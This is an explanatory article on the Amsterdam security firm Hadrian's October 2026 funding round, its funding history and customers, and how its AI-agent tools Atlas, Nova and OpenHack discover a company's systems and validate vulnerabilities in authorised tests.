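# Hadrian's $40 million funding round and its AI-run security testing

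## The October 2026 round and the company behind it

Hadrian is an Amsterdam company that sells offensive security. It attacks customers' systems, with permission, to find ways in that the customers can close before criminals find them. Software does most of this work, using AI agents (language models that choose and carry out a series of actions with tools). On 6 October 2026 Hadrian announced that it had raised $40 million, bringing its total since founding to $65 million.

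Two venture capital firms, Forgepoint Capital International and SmartFin, led the round. Forgepoint Capital International is the London arm of Forgepoint Capital, a US firm that specialises in cybersecurity, AI and infrastructure software and manages more than $1.2 billion. SmartFin, in Brussels, manages over €600 million and backs European companies that sell technology to other businesses. Four existing investors also took part. HV Capital and Picus Capital are German venture firms, and Motive Partners is a US private equity firm focused on financial technology. Oetker Ventures invests in start-ups for a family group whose other businesses range from sparkling wine to hotels, according to Oetker Hotels' *About Oetker Collection KG*.

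Hadrian plans to spend the money on its engineering and research teams and on expanding in the US, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. ChannelNews, a French trade publication that converted the sum to €35.7 million, adds that Hadrian is widening its programme for sales partners. It wants partners including resellers, firms that run security for other companies, and firms that sell penetration tests, whose manual work Hadrian's software is meant to speed up or replace.

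Hadrian did not disclose its valuation, its revenue or how much each of the six investors put in. If the investors bought a tenth of the company for $40 million, they valued it at $400 million; if they bought a quarter, they valued it at $160 million. No public information shows which is closer. Saumitra Dubey, a partner at SmartFin, praised Hadrian's growing contract values and "exceptional" retention of large customers, but gave no figure for either. ChannelNews calls the deal a Series B, usually a start-up's second large round after seed funding, but that label does not appear in Hadrian's announcement.

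Hadrian's round is large by Dutch standards. In June 2026 Eye Security, a company from The Hague, raised €60 million, which it called the largest investment ever in a Dutch cybersecurity start-up (IO+, *Largest Dutch cybersecurity investment ever*, 2026). Hadrian's round is about 60% of that, though American rivals have raised several times as much. Forgepoint came to Europe because it saw a shortage of money for security companies past their early years. Preqin News counted 293 early-stage rounds in Europe since 2019 and 22 later ones. However, it counts a Series B as early-stage, so if ChannelNews is right to call Hadrian's round a Series B, the deal belongs to the group with more funding available.

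Hadrian Automation is a separate US company. According to CapitalG's *Hadrian*, it builds automated factories for space and defence manufacturers. Funding databases have confused it with the security company. SignalBase lists a $1.4 billion round for the security company, and Seedtable's *Hadrian* lists $460.5 million in funding for a "platform that simulates hacker attacks".

### Scanners, penetration tests and what they miss

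An organisation's external attack surface is everything it exposes to the internet, including systems it has forgotten. For a bicycle-parts wholesaler, this might include its web shop, its mail server, the page where employees log in from home, and a trial copy of the shop that a contractor put online two years ago and nobody took down. An exposure is a flaw, misconfiguration or leaked secret that an outsider can reach on any of these systems.

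The cheapest way to look for exposures is a vulnerability scanner, software that compares systems with a list of known flaws and reports possible matches. The wholesaler can run one every night. Suppose it reports forty matches. The scanner has not tried to break in, so many may be false positives, reported weaknesses that aren't real. Perhaps the shop never uses the faulty component, or another safeguard blocks access to it. Someone in a small IT department has to work out which of the forty matter.

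Another weakness of scanners is that they score each finding in isolation, while attackers combine them, according to Help Net Security's *Armadin raises $255.5 million to expand AI offensive security platform* (2026), an article about one of Hadrian's American rivals. An old staff password on the trial copy and a login page that asks only for a password each look like minor problems, but together they may let a stranger into the company.

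A penetration test, or pentest, is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find and prove its weaknesses. Every March the wholesaler hires two people for a week and agrees on a scope with them, meaning the systems and actions it authorises. The scope is the web shop. The testers discover that one customer can open another customer's invoices, and they attach the evidence to their report. No list of known flaws contains this one, because it exists only in the wholesaler's own code. It is also clearly exploitable, because the testers used it to get data they should not have had.

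If the wholesaler updates its shop every week but tests it only once a year, fifty-one of the year's fifty-two versions go online untested. A flaw introduced at a random time will wait about six months on average before anyone looks for it. The trial copy is never tested, because whoever wrote the scope forgot that it existed.

Hadrian (2022) made a similar point about forgotten systems when it announced an earlier round, saying that conventional tests tend to focus on the areas a company already believes to be vulnerable. It cited an estimate from the research firm ESG that IT staff are unaware of 30% to 40% of their company's attack surface. Hadrian sells an alternative to the yearly test, so it has a commercial interest in criticizing it. The argument about timing does not depend on a vendor's figures, because it follows from the tests being a year apart. How much the forgotten systems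 matter depends on the company. A wholesaler with four systems could list and check them in an afternoon, but that would not work for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, which Silicon Canals describes as having tens of thousands of connected devices and services.

AI agents are supposed to run at any time, as a scanner can, and try things out as a human tester does. An agent receives a target and a set of tools, takes a step, and uses the result to choose the next one. When it finds a suspected exposure, it can test whether the exposure is exploitable before reporting it, which the industry calls validation. Hadrian sells this in two products: Atlas, which continuously monitors the whole external attack surface, and Nova, which runs penetration tests on demand.

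### The founders

According to Hadrian's *Our mission is to make every company harder to hack*, Rogier Fischer and Olivier Beg met on an online forum in 2009, when both were 13, and within a few years were hacking for Dutch banks and technology companies with permission. The company's own earlier account, in *Announcement* (2021), is a little more dramatic and has the two earning substantial bounties, rewards companies pay to outsiders who report flaws, from PayPal, Yahoo and major banks before they turned 14.

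Fischer traces Hadrian back to LiteBit, a Dutch cryptocurrency exchange he co-founded at 17. Attackers bombarded the exchange constantly, he recalled in London Business School's *Hadrian, a tech startup co-founded by LBS MBA students raises €2.5m*. LiteBit worked with several security vendors, but none could test its defences to his satisfaction, so he decided to do it himself. He and Maurice Clin were then studying for MBAs at the school. They launched Hadrian in August 2021 with Beg and a cloud architect, Tijl van Vliet.

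Accounts from 2021 to 2023 name four founders, including Van Vliet, but the October 2026 announcement names only Fischer, Beg and Clin. The company's current leadership page gives the title of co-founder to seven people, including the chief technology officer, the chief operating officer and the head of the North American business, so the title does not reliably show who was there in 2021. Fischer has been chief executive throughout, and Beg is now chief hacking officer.

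In 2021, Clin set a target for Hadrian to become a top-50 security company within five years, which is about now. He did not say by what measure, and without published revenue it is hard to think of one that an outsider could check.

### The first $25 million

Hadrian's founders signed an investor's written offer one month after they formed the company, according to London Business School's *Founder Spotlight Series*, and waited to announce the funding until November 2021, when the product was further along. Village Global, a San Francisco venture firm, and Slimmer AI, an Amsterdam company that builds and funds AI start-ups, led the €2.5 million pre-seed round. Hadrian had four launch customers at that point.

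In June 2022 the company raised a seed round of €10.5 million, which it described as unsolicited. HV Capital led the round, and Picus Capital joined. The money was partly meant to prepare for expansion into the US, so the American plans in the 2026 announcement are at least four years old. Arghire's *Hadrian Raises $11 Million for Offensive Security Platform*, on the trade site SecurityWeek, put total funding after the seed round at $13.7 million.

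Those figures do not add up to the $65 million total that Hadrian now reports. Subtracting the new $40 million leaves $25 million raised before October 2026. The two early rounds account for $13.7 million of that, so about $11 million must have come in between. Exchange rates explain only a small part of the gap. The early rounds total €13 million, which is $14.6 million at the rate ChannelNews used for the new round, and that still leaves $10.4 million.

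One investment falls in the right period. On 24 January 2023, Hadrian announced that ABN AMRO Ventures, the bank's venture capital arm, had bought into the company. Neither side disclosed the amount. Tech.eu's database entry *Hadrian* lists this as the company's third round, with no amount given and no other round between it and the new one.

Preqin's *Hadrian Security B. V* lists a €10.5 million investment from ABN AMRO Ventures in January 2023, but this is most likely the earlier seed round entered a second time. The same profile has HV Capital leading a seed round on the same date for the same amount, which is also the size of the seed round from seven months earlier. The ABN AMRO figure would fill the gap almost exactly, and an investment of about €10 million was possible, though large for a fund with €150 million under management and more than 20 companies to spread it over.

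Motive Partners probably became a shareholder through the bank's investment. Bloomberg Law's *ABN Amro Combines Venture Arm With Motive Partners' Platform* (2023) reports that Motive's venture unit took on 15 early-stage investments from ABN AMRO in October 2023. POELLATH (2023), the law firm that advised Motive on the deal, does not name the 15 companies. However, Hugo Bongers, who ran ABN AMRO Ventures when it invested in Hadrian, moved to Motive that year, and Motive Partners' *Hugo Bongers* says he now sits on Hadrian's board. If Motive inherited its stake this way, it need not have paid Hadrian anything before October 2026, and its presence among the existing investors is not evidence of a missing round.

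It is unclear when or how Oetker Ventures first invested in Hadrian. Hadrian calls it an existing investor, but it appears in none of the funding announcements of 2021, 2022 and 2023. The family group, then called Geschwister Oetker, announced several start-up investments in late 2023 and early 2024, but Hadrian was not among them. Oetker may have joined an unannounced round, or it may have bought shares from an earlier backer, in which case the money went to the seller and not to Hadrian.

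The trade press calls Hadrian's latest round a Series B, but the company seems never to have announced a Series A. An unannounced Series A after January 2023 that included Oetker would explain the label and some or all of the $11 million. This is a guess, and a large investment by the bank would explain the money equally well.

### The customers

Hadrian claims on its website that security teams at more than 300 enterprises use its software. It does not say how many of those enterprises pay, how much they spend, or whether the count includes customers who come through partners.

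The October announcement lists seven customers: the US drug distributor McKesson, the media group NBCUniversal, the investment firm Francisco Partners, the oil company TotalEnergies, the travel technology company Amadeus, the home-improvement chain Leroy Merlin and the Dutch shipbuilder Damen. Elsewhere, Hadrian also lists Siemens Energy, the software group Visma, Breeze Airways and a consumer finance arm of the French bank Crédit Agricole. It describes its typical customer as an organisation of 300 to 10,000 employees that has its own security department and must comply with a regulation or standard. McKesson, TotalEnergies and Siemens Energy are all far bigger than that, so the famous customers are a poor guide to the other three hundred or so.

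Alessio Setaro of Leroy Merlin gave Hadrian a quotation for its 2022 announcement, when he was head of information security at the chain's Italian business, and another for the 2026 one. The two quotations are decent evidence that at least one customer stayed for four years, but they don't show how much of Leroy Merlin, which operates in many countries, uses the product. In 2026, Setaro talked about finding systems that have slipped out of the company's control and testing them as an attacker would. Hans Quivooij, head of information security at Damen, makes a similar point, contrasting Hadrian with the periodic assessments and known inventory that his team used to rely on.

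Tiago Teles, a security lead at ABN AMRO, said in January 2023 that Hadrian could do for thousands of systems in minutes what usually took a team of engineers a few weeks for one. He said this in the announcement of the bank's investment in Hadrian, and neither he nor Hadrian published a measurement to support the claim.

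## How Atlas and Nova work

Hadrian's Atlas maps and tests everything a customer has on the internet, as the platform that Teles praised in 2023 did. Nova, which Hadrian launched in March 2026, tests a single web application to find out how far an attacker could get. Customers can buy either product alone. Neither needs installation, because both run from Hadrian's cloud and test the customer's systems from outside, as an attacker would.

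Almost everything publicly known about how Atlas and Nova work comes from Hadrian's product pages, its blog, its contract for Nova and a conference talk by its head of AI. Outsiders can inspect only a few supporting tools that Hadrian gives away, including Subwiz, a small language model that helps find forgotten systems.

### How Atlas finds a company's systems

Atlas first builds an inventory of the customer's domains, IP addresses, certificates, cloud services and applications. A large part of the inventory is subdomains, which are names in front of a company's main domain, like "shop" in shop.example.com. Each one can lead to a different machine. A contractor can set one up in minutes, and the company can easily forget it exists.

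According to Hadrian's *Atlas + Nova*, passive scans, which gather information without trying to break in, run every hour. If the bicycle-parts wholesaler's contractor puts a new system online at noon, Atlas could list it by one o'clock, provided the scan picks up a trace of it. Hadrian has not published how long new systems take to show up in practice.

Atlas also has to work out whether a page belongs to the customer. Hadrian's head of AI explained this step at Black Hat USA, a large security conference, seven months before Nova came out. Meinke (2025), in *Presentation*, described software that examines a page's code, logo, wording and layout. A mistake could send tests to a stranger's system. It could also raise the customer's bill, because Hadrian charges for Atlas by the number of assets.

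The software next identifies what a page is for. Conventional tests follow rules that engineers write in advance. Meinke gives the example of a test that finds a password field by looking for the word "password", which fails on a Dutch page that asks for a "wachtwoord". Engineers can add the Dutch word, but they end up adding hundreds of such exceptions. Hadrian instead uses models to tell a login portal from a registration form or a shopping cart. Another model estimates the age of a page, since older technology is more likely to have flaws. The software then cuts megabytes of raw data down to the details that matter for an attack, such as the page's title and text fields, and passes only those to a large language model.

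### Subwiz and the subdomains missing from public records

A website needs a certificate so that browsers can check they have reached the right site. Certificates end up in public logs, along with the names they cover, so the logs are a good place to look for subdomains. But a company can get a wildcard certificate, which covers every name under its domain without listing any of them. In Hadrian's *How AI is transforming subdomain enumeration* (2025), Meinke gave wildcard certificates as a reason for building Subwiz. The usual fallback is to try thousands of common names from a fixed list and see which ones exist, but no general list reflects the naming habits of a particular company.

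Subwiz uses the subdomains already on record to predict others. According to PyPI's *subwiz*, the model's page in the public library of Python software, it has 17.3 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. That makes it small enough to run on a laptop. Hadrian trained it on lists of subdomains totaling 26 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write.

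Subwiz builds many names at once, whereas a chatbot normally produces one answer. It builds them fragment by fragment, keeping the most likely partial names at each step, and by default ends up with the 500 most likely full names. It then looks up each one in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses, and discards those that don't exist. The names that exist become part of the input for another round of guesses, and the process can repeat up to five times.

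If the wholesaler's known subdomains are "shop", "mail" and "mail-test", a model trained on subdomains from thousands of companies that label their trial systems the same way would probably rank "shop-test" high. If the contractor had given the trial shop an unrelated name, Subwiz would have little basis for predicting it.

When Hadrian launched Subwiz, it reported in *Dutch company pioneers custom trained AI-tool for subdomain detection in cybersecurity* (2025) that the tool had found 10.4% more subdomains than traditional methods. For a company with 200 known subdomains, that would mean about 21 more. A month later Meinke said the gain on customers' systems was "up to" 10%, a weaker claim because it gives only the best case. At Black Hat he said that Subwiz found 12% more subdomains than a version of ChatGPT trained for the same task. Because that is a different comparison, the figures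 do not show that Subwiz improved over the summer.

Hadrian did not publish the domains it used for any of these tests, but anyone can download Subwiz and run a comparison. Even a 10% gain could matter. According to Hadrian, many of the additional subdomains were never meant for the public and included old systems and neglected test environments. Those are more likely than a company's main website to run outdated software.

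### How Atlas tests what it finds

Atlas starts new tests when something changes, whereas a nightly vulnerability scanner runs on a timetable. The change may be a new subdomain, a newly opened port (a numbered channel through which a machine accepts connections), or a newly published flaw in software the customer uses. Hadrian says that after a flaw is published, Atlas can identify the affected systems within hours and test them. Keeping an inventory helps here because a company that does not know what software it runs has to find out before it can judge whether the flaw matters.

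AI agents carry out the tests. Another version of Hadrian's *Atlas + Nova* describes each agent as built for a specific class of attack.

Meinke gave an example in which several agents passed work from one to the next. The first found an unknown subdomain and judged it more likely than others to contain a flaw. A second recognised it as an open directory, a folder of files that anyone could browse. A third read a few promising files and found two passwords. The passwords might have expired years earlier, so the software tried them on the customer's other systems and logged in to one. That login validated the finding, which Atlas could otherwise have reported only as a suspicion.

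In another such folder, Hadrian's software found a passport. Meinke said no engineer would have written a rule to look for one, but a language model could identify it as sensitive.

His other example was a known flaw with no public attack code. One agent studied the software maker's patch, worked out what it fixed and wrote a test, which another agent ran successfully in an isolated environment. A conventional scanner can check for a new flaw only after someone has written the check. If agents can reliably write their own, customers will learn sooner whether they are affected.

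Meinke presumably chose these examples because they worked, and he gave no success rate. He also said that Hadrian had trained its own versions of language models on more than 100,000 hacking challenges and that this more than doubled their performance on internal tests. The improvement is hard to judge without the starting score, because a doubling could mean going from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%.

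Customers receive the inventory and a list of the exposures that Atlas validated, with evidence for each. This spares the wholesaler's IT department most of the work of sorting through a scanner's results. But some real flaws are hard to prove safely from outside, and they could be left off the list if Atlas strictly reports only what it has proven. Hadrian does not say what happens to suspected flaws that Atlas can neither confirm nor rule out. Whether Hadrian has eliminated false positives, as it claims, depends on how it counts them.

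Hadrian publishes no price for Atlas. Pathak (2026), in *Hadrian Pricing 2026*, notes that Hadrian also doesn't define an asset, so a buyer cannot tell whether a domain and the IP address behind it count once or twice. Pathak was writing for CodeAnt AI, a competitor, but the omission is easy to confirm on Hadrian's pricing page. An assessment for mergers and acquisitions and a search for employees' stolen passwords cost extra. Passguard, an outside company, supplies the data on stolen passwords, according to Hadrian's *Sub-Processors* (2026), a list of the companies that handle data for it.

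### How Nova tests one application

A Nova customer chooses a web application and starts the test. Hadrian's contract for Nova limits each test to one application at one web address (Hadrian, 2026). The customer can add login details, background on how the application works, and areas to focus on or avoid. Hadrian decides which agents to use and how they proceed, and the customer cannot change that.

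Customers who also have Atlas can choose the target from its inventory. Nova then starts with information about the technology behind the application and recent changes. TechSpective (2026), a technology site, reports that Nova keeps its knowledge of a customer's systems from one test to the next. For customers who buy Nova alone, it starts with knowledge of their systems only from the second test onwards.

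Hadrian's *What does it take to make agentic pentesting trustworthy?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test. Nova begins with reconnaissance. It looks for the application's endpoints, which are the addresses where the application accepts requests, and groups them by function. In the wholesaler's shop, one group might cover logging in, another orders, and a third product photos.

Specialist agents then examine the groups, each looking for a particular kind of weakness. One specialises in business logic, the rules an application is supposed to enforce. An online shop breaks such a rule if it lets a customer change an item's price before checkout. Every request the customer sends may look valid, so the agent has to work out how the shop should behave and then look for departures from that.

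Hadrian runs every specialist on every group, including many combinations that will almost certainly find nothing. It chose this over having one model look over the application first and decide which specialists to send where, because it considers each decision to skip a test, however sensible it looks, a chance to miss a flaw.

Suppose, for illustration, that the shop has 8 groups and Nova has 12 specialists, which makes 96 combinations. A model that picked the 24 most promising ones would save three quarters of the work. If four of the 96 combinations would each reveal a flaw, and the model has a 95% chance of keeping each of them, the chance that it keeps all four is 0.95 to the fourth power, or about 81%. In nearly one test out of five, the customer's report would miss a flaw because the model had skipped the combination that reveals it. A human tester with a week has to choose which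 combinations to try, but software can run the other 72 for the price of the computing.

Running more tests increases Hadrian's spending on model use and adds traffic to the customer's application. A specialist can also miss a flaw even when it runs in the right place, and Hadrian does not promise in the contract that Nova will find every vulnerability.

Atlas seems to do the opposite. In Meinke's example, its agents concentrated on a subdomain because a model had flagged it as promising. This makes sense because running everything everywhere is affordable for one application but could become very expensive if done daily across a bank's tens of thousands of systems.

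Some of Nova's specialist agents soon have nothing to test. The business-logic agent, for example, may determine that a group of static files, such as product photos, contains no rules to break. Nova records that decision, so the customer can distinguish a test that an agent considered and ruled out from one that never ran. A conventional report that lists only flaws might not mention the checkout, either because it was sound or because the testers ran out of time.

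After this thorough first sweep, a planner reviews the confirmed findings, the oddities and the investigations that need more work. It can follow a lead by sending a specialist back to a particular endpoint, or by creating a new investigation for something that fits no existing category. Human testers do much the same when they find a weak check in one place and try similar places next.

To validate a finding, Nova keeps the requests and responses that demonstrate the flaw, repeats the attack where appropriate and checks that the response supports the conclusion. It then removes duplicates, since several specialists may find and report the same flaw in different ways. Finally, one of Hadrian's security experts reviews the result before it reaches the customer.

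People also take part earlier, helping with scoping and running safety checks before higher-risk tests, according to Hadrian's *Agentic pentesting*. Hadrian (2026) therefore exaggerated when it called Nova "fully autonomous" in its launch announcement, which also listed human review among the product's features.

The final review can catch a mistaken finding but is much less useful for spotting a missed flaw, because the reviewer starts from what the agents reported. Hadrian's *What is agentic pentesting?* (2026) says human testers still have a role in examining complex business logic and unusual application behaviour. An agent might overlook a flaw in these areas without leaving any sign that something was wrong.

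### From a forgotten shop to another customer's order

Suppose the wholesaler's trial shop is still online at "shop-test" two years after the contractor left, and the wholesaler signs up for Atlas. Subwiz predicts the name, and the domain name system returns an address for it. The page has the wholesaler's logo and the real shop's layout, so Atlas attributes it to the wholesaler. Atlas then classifies the page as a shop with a login, detects that the software is old and starts its tests.

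The IT manager realises that the trial shop runs much of the same code as the real one, and that a penetration test there would not disturb any paying customers. Instead of switching it off, which would be easiest, she enters its address in Nova and starts a test.

Reconnaissance groups the order pages separately. A specialist in access control, the rules about who may see what, checks whether one customer can read another's orders. Nova can sign up for accounts as a shopper would, so it creates two, named Anna and Bram, and places an order from each.

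When Anna looks at her order, her browser sends the shop two pieces of data. The shop uses the order's identifier, say 1041, to find the right record, and a login token to identify who is asking. Bram's order is number 1042, and he has his own token.

The agent can swap either detail, and Bram's order may appear on the screen either way. Hadrian explains in its account of Nova's design that only one of those results is a flaw.

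| Login token | Order requested | The shop's response | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna's | Anna's, 1041 | Shows the order | The shop works normally |
| Anna's | Bram's, 1042 | Refuses | The shop protected this order |
| Anna's | Bram's, 1042 | Shows the order | Anna can read Bram's order, which is a flaw |
| Bram's | Bram's, 1042 | Shows the order | Nothing, because Bram is reading his own order |

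Swapping the identifier tests whether the shop checks who owns an order, while swapping the token only changes who is logged in. A simple program can make both swaps thousands of times, but if it counts every appearance of Bram's order as a success, it will report a flaw in a secure shop. To avoid that error, the agent has to understand what the identifier and token mean.

Even the result in the third row can be legitimate. If Anna and Bram work for the same bicycle shop and share a business account, the wholesaler may want them to see each other's orders. The response alone wouldn't show this. The agent would need information about what the wholesaler intended, which is why the background a customer supplies can affect the quality of the test.

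Here, Anna and Bram are strangers, and the shop shows Anna Bram's order. Validation repeats the request and confirms that the order belongs to Bram. The planner then sends the specialist to the invoices and delivery addresses, where the same check may be missing. If other agents have reported the problem too, Nova merges their findings, and a reviewer at Hadrian approves the result.

The contract ties each test to one address, so this test covered only "shop-test" and did not prove that the real shop has the same flaw. But the wholesaler's developers now know which check to look for in the shared code and can correct it in both places.

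### What a test costs and what the customer gets

Most Nova tests take 24 to 48 hours, depending on scope, according to Hadrian's *Nova*. Results appear while the test is running. Nova is faster than a manual test partly because the testing itself takes less time and partly because there are no testers to book. Hadrian does not separately state how long the human review takes.

Hadrian introduced three sizes of Nova test on 23 November 2026, as reported in IT Business Net's *Hadrian Expands Nova to Enable Release-Driven Pentesting* (2026). Prices start at €1,250 before VAT for the smallest, Micro Nova, which tests one feature, one flow such as the login or checkout, or one recent change. The middle size, named Nova, covers a standard application such as an online shop. Super Nova is for complicated applications, including those that several organisations share or that have many levels of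 permission.

Hadrian's website lists no price for the two larger sizes. On 31 July, the entry price was €3,000, and Pathak recorded that it covered one web application. The entry price has since fallen 58% to €1,250, but it now buys a smaller test. There is no public information on whether a full test costs more or less than it did in July.

Mats Mulder, Hadrian's head of product, said that the company did not want to cut costs by leaving out kinds of vulnerability. All three sizes use the same agents and look for the same flaws, but a smaller test covers less of the application. It can therefore miss a flaw when a change in one part of the application breaks another. If a new checkout changes how the shop stores order numbers, the invoice page might start showing invoices to the wrong customers, and a Micro Nova test of the checkout could miss it.

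The wholesaler updates its shop every week, so running a Micro Nova test on each release would cost €65,000 a year at the list price. Bundles would reduce that, but Hadrian does not publish the discount. Customers can spend the same credits on any size of test, so the wholesaler might buy one full test and then a few small ones for the riskiest changes. Under the contract from May 2026, unused tests expire at the end of the contract year, so it should plan the number carefully.

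Hadrian will retest corrected flaws for free for 12 months. In July, Pathak complained that the public terms did not specify how many retests a customer got or whether they cost extra. The November announcement settles at least the price. Retests matter because developers sometimes correct a symptom and leave the cause. In the example, they might hide the link to Bram's order while the shop still returns the order on request.

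Each finding in the report includes proof that the flaw is exploitable, steps to reproduce it, an explanation of the risk and advice on fixing the flaw. The customer can also look up every request and response, the tests Nova ran and the agents' reasoning, so a developer who doubts a finding can check it without asking Hadrian. For a Micro Nova test, the report lists the functions the agents tested so that nobody mistakes it for a test of the whole application.

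The report also relates the results to security standards that customers may have to meet, including SOC 2 (an American auditing standard), ISO 27001 (an international standard), and the EU's NIS2 rules for important sectors and DORA rules for financial firms. Customers can use the report as evidence in an audit, but Hadrian states in the contract that Nova itself is not certified under any of them.

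IT Business Net reports that Nova covers the categories of the OWASP Top 10 that a tester can check from outside. The Top 10 is a widely used list of the main security risks in web applications, published by the non-profit organisation OWASP. One risk on the list that is hard to check from outside is a failure to log attacks, because an outsider usually can't see a company's logs. Hadrian's pricing page also lists business logic flaws and attacks on an application's own AI features.

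Since November, customers have also been able to start a test from a CI pipeline, the software that automatically builds and checks new versions of a program. In 2027, Hadrian plans to run Micro Nova automatically with every release and test only what has changed. It also wants the software to detect and confirm fixes on its own. If that works, the wholesaler's fifty-one untested versions a year could fall to zero, at least for the parts that change.

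The human reviewers could then become a bottleneck. TechSpective predicts that agentic tools will eventually produce more than people can meaningfully review, and says Fischer knows this. A rough calculation suggests that the limit is some way off. If 300 customers each tested one release a week, and each test produced five findings that took fifteen minutes each to review, reviewing them would take 19,500 hours a year, or about a dozen full-time reviewers. With fifty findings per test, Hadrian would need more than a hundred reviewers.

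### What Hadrian has not published

Hadrian does not say which models run Nova, but it states in its August 2026 list of outside companies that it uses OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts in the EU. The list does not give the versions, and OpenAI's models differ greatly in ability and price. It is also unclear whether Hadrian still uses the models it had trained on hacking challenges by 2025.

The model version matters to anyone who compares two tests. If Nova finds three flaws in March and seven in September, the application may have become worse, or Hadrian may have switched to a better model. Under the contract, Hadrian gives customers 15 days' notice of important additions to its list of suppliers. Replacing one OpenAI model with another on Microsoft's service would not add a supplier, so the customer might never find out.

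Hadrian has not published the number of specialists or a full list of what they look for. It also has not said how the planner decides to drop a lead or what a test typically costs to run. Perhaps the most important omission is whether a different model does the validation, which Hadrian calls independent. If the same model finds and checks a flaw, a misunderstanding about login tokens, for example, could go uncorrected and reach the human reviewer.

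Hadrian has released OpenHack, a method for the related task of reviewing source code with AI agents, and lists it among its free tools alongside Subwiz. There is no public equivalent for Nova's agents. Nova's customers can see much more than the public can, including the agents' reasoning in their own tests, but the contract forbids them to publish any results without Hadrian's written consent, unless a law or a regulator requires it.

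## OpenHack, the method Hadrian has published

On 20 May 2026 Hadrian released OpenHack, a free tool that uses AI agents to find flaws in source code. It is related to Nova, but Nova tests a running application from outside, without its source code. Outsiders can inspect OpenHack, including the instructions its agents receive, and its MIT licence lets anyone use and change it.

OpenHack is a set of instructions, commands and file formats for use inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory, tasks and limits. It does not include a model. Many programmers already have a suitable harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. They can use it with OpenHack to review a codebase (all the source code of one application), and can approve each phase before the next begins.

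### Two causes of bad reports

The obvious way to use a strong model is to give it a codebase and ask what is vulnerable. In *OpenHack* (2026), the blog post that introduced the tool, Hadrian says this usually produces a mix of real flaws, invented ones and real ones with the wrong explanation. Sorting them can take longer than reading the code.

Hadrian blames two faults for most of this. One is a prompt without a defined question. An agent that has to decide whether the bicycle-parts wholesaler's shop is secure could look anywhere and has no clear stopping point. Asking whether a logged-in customer can download another customer's invoice establishes which code the agent should read and what would count as proof.

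The other fault is letting an agent judge its own findings. An agent that has misread code may well repeat the mistake when it checks its work.

### From a place in the code to a finding

OpenHack splits a review into small steps and saves the result of each in a file. The chain has seven links:

1. A recon item is a place in the code that may deserve a closer look, such as an upload function, a login check or an admin page.
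2. A routing unit is a group of related recon items that an agent can review together, such as everything involved in logging in. Hadrian says this grouping turns tens of thousands of raw matches into hundreds of units.
3. A scenario is a single assignment, with one routing unit, one expert and one question to prove.
4. A scenario result is the expert's answer after reading the code. The expert can mark the suspected flaw as verified, as a candidate or as rejected, or ask for more context.
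5. A finding candidate is a suspected flaw together with the expert's evidence for it.
6. A triage decision is a separate agent's ruling on the candidate. This agent considers whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, how much damage would follow and whether the expert rated it correctly.
7. A finding is the report that OpenHack produces when the triage agent accepts a candidate, sometimes at a lower severity.

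Each expert is an agent with instructions for one family of flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenHack* reports 12 families, most of them from the OWASP Top 10. The instructions describe in ordinary prose the evidence an expert must collect, so a bank could add an expert on payment systems without writing a program.

A router agent decides which expert examines which unit. If the invoice page might lack a permission check and might also pass a customer's text into a database command, the router creates a separate scenario for each flaw, because an agent working on both could find one and neglect the other. An expert has to establish who can open the page to prove the first flaw and trace what happens to the text to prove the second.

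Nova has no such router and runs every specialist on every group. With 300 routing units and 12 experts, the same policy would require 3,600 scenarios, so OpenHack lets a model choose among them. The router must either create a scenario for each promising unit or record why it did not, and the command that saves the plan fails if any of these units has neither. This prevents accidental omissions, but the router can still skip a unit for a bad reason.

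### One candidate accepted, one rejected

Suppose the wholesaler's developers run OpenHack on their shop. It groups the code that looks up and displays invoices into one routing unit. The router assigns this unit to the access-control expert to determine whether a customer can open someone else's invoice. The expert finds that the code checks whether the customer is logged in, but not whether the invoice is theirs. It records the relevant lines as a finding candidate. The triage agent follows the same path through the code, finds no later check and accepts the candidate.

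Another expert notices a function that inserts text directly into a database command. This can be a serious flaw if a stranger supplies the text, so the expert proposes a second candidate and rates it critical. But the candidate's evidence also shows that the function is used only by a nightly job that imports the wholesaler's own product codes. No outsider can supply the text, so the triage agent rejects the candidate. OpenHack keeps the decision and the reason on file, which would help if a developer later connected the function to the shop's search box.

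The triage agent helps more if it makes different mistakes from the experts. For example, if the experts propose 40 false candidates and the triage agent catches nine out of ten, four get through. But if 20 of the 40 rest on a misunderstanding that the triage agent shares with the experts, all 20 get through, along with two of the others. OpenHack gives the triage agent a different prompt, but Hadrian does not require a different model, so shared misunderstandings are a real possibility.

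Trying the attack would settle many of these cases, but OpenHack's last phase, which Hadrian calls validation, only confirms that each finding has a complete trail of files behind it. Jackson (2026) says in *Hadrian OpenHack Finds Bugs Better with AI Pentesting* that the tool also writes exploits, though Hadrian does not list a successful attack among the conditions for a finding.

A similar open-source tool does include this step. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes how the software narrows the 15,232 functions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, to 390 that outside input can reach, and then to 49 that a model considers exposed. A model tries to work out an attack on each of the 49, and the software tests the plausible attacks in a sealed-off environment. If the test itself breaks, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it.

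### The Dutch government software study

A week before it released OpenHack, Hadrian made the news with a study of about a dozen open-source applications used by the Dutch government. It reported finding hundreds of issues within hours. In its press release, Hadrian (2026) says its researchers used an "advanced version" of the method in a custom harness. People who download OpenHack may therefore get different results.

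The most serious flaw let someone without an account read files on a server. According to the blog post, an attacker could use this to run commands in the application's environment on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The press release instead mentions exposed server credentials and access to a database. Either would be critical, but running commands usually gives an attacker more power than access to one database.

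Hadrian says cheaper models also found a top-severity flaw in one of the applications, at a few cents per run. Tastan Sevinc (2026), in *Dutch cyber officials warn AI accelerating discovery of software vulnerabilities*, reports a demonstration that Fischer gave to the broadcaster NOS. He had found a flaw that exposed passwords on a government website, using a cheap OpenAI model and spending about €10 in total. It is unclear whether this was the same flaw. The two prices are compatible if a "run" is a single scenario, because €10 would buy 200 scenarios at five cents each. But in OpenHack's commands, a run is the review of a whole codebase.

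Neither the blog post nor the press release gives the number of issues that Hadrian confirmed or the government fixed. The blog post calls the findings "issues" and the press release calls them "vulnerabilities", so they could be anything from unchecked candidates to confirmed flaws. If there were 300 and a person needed half an hour to check each, checking alone would take 150 hours, so the "matter of hours" probably covers only the software's work.

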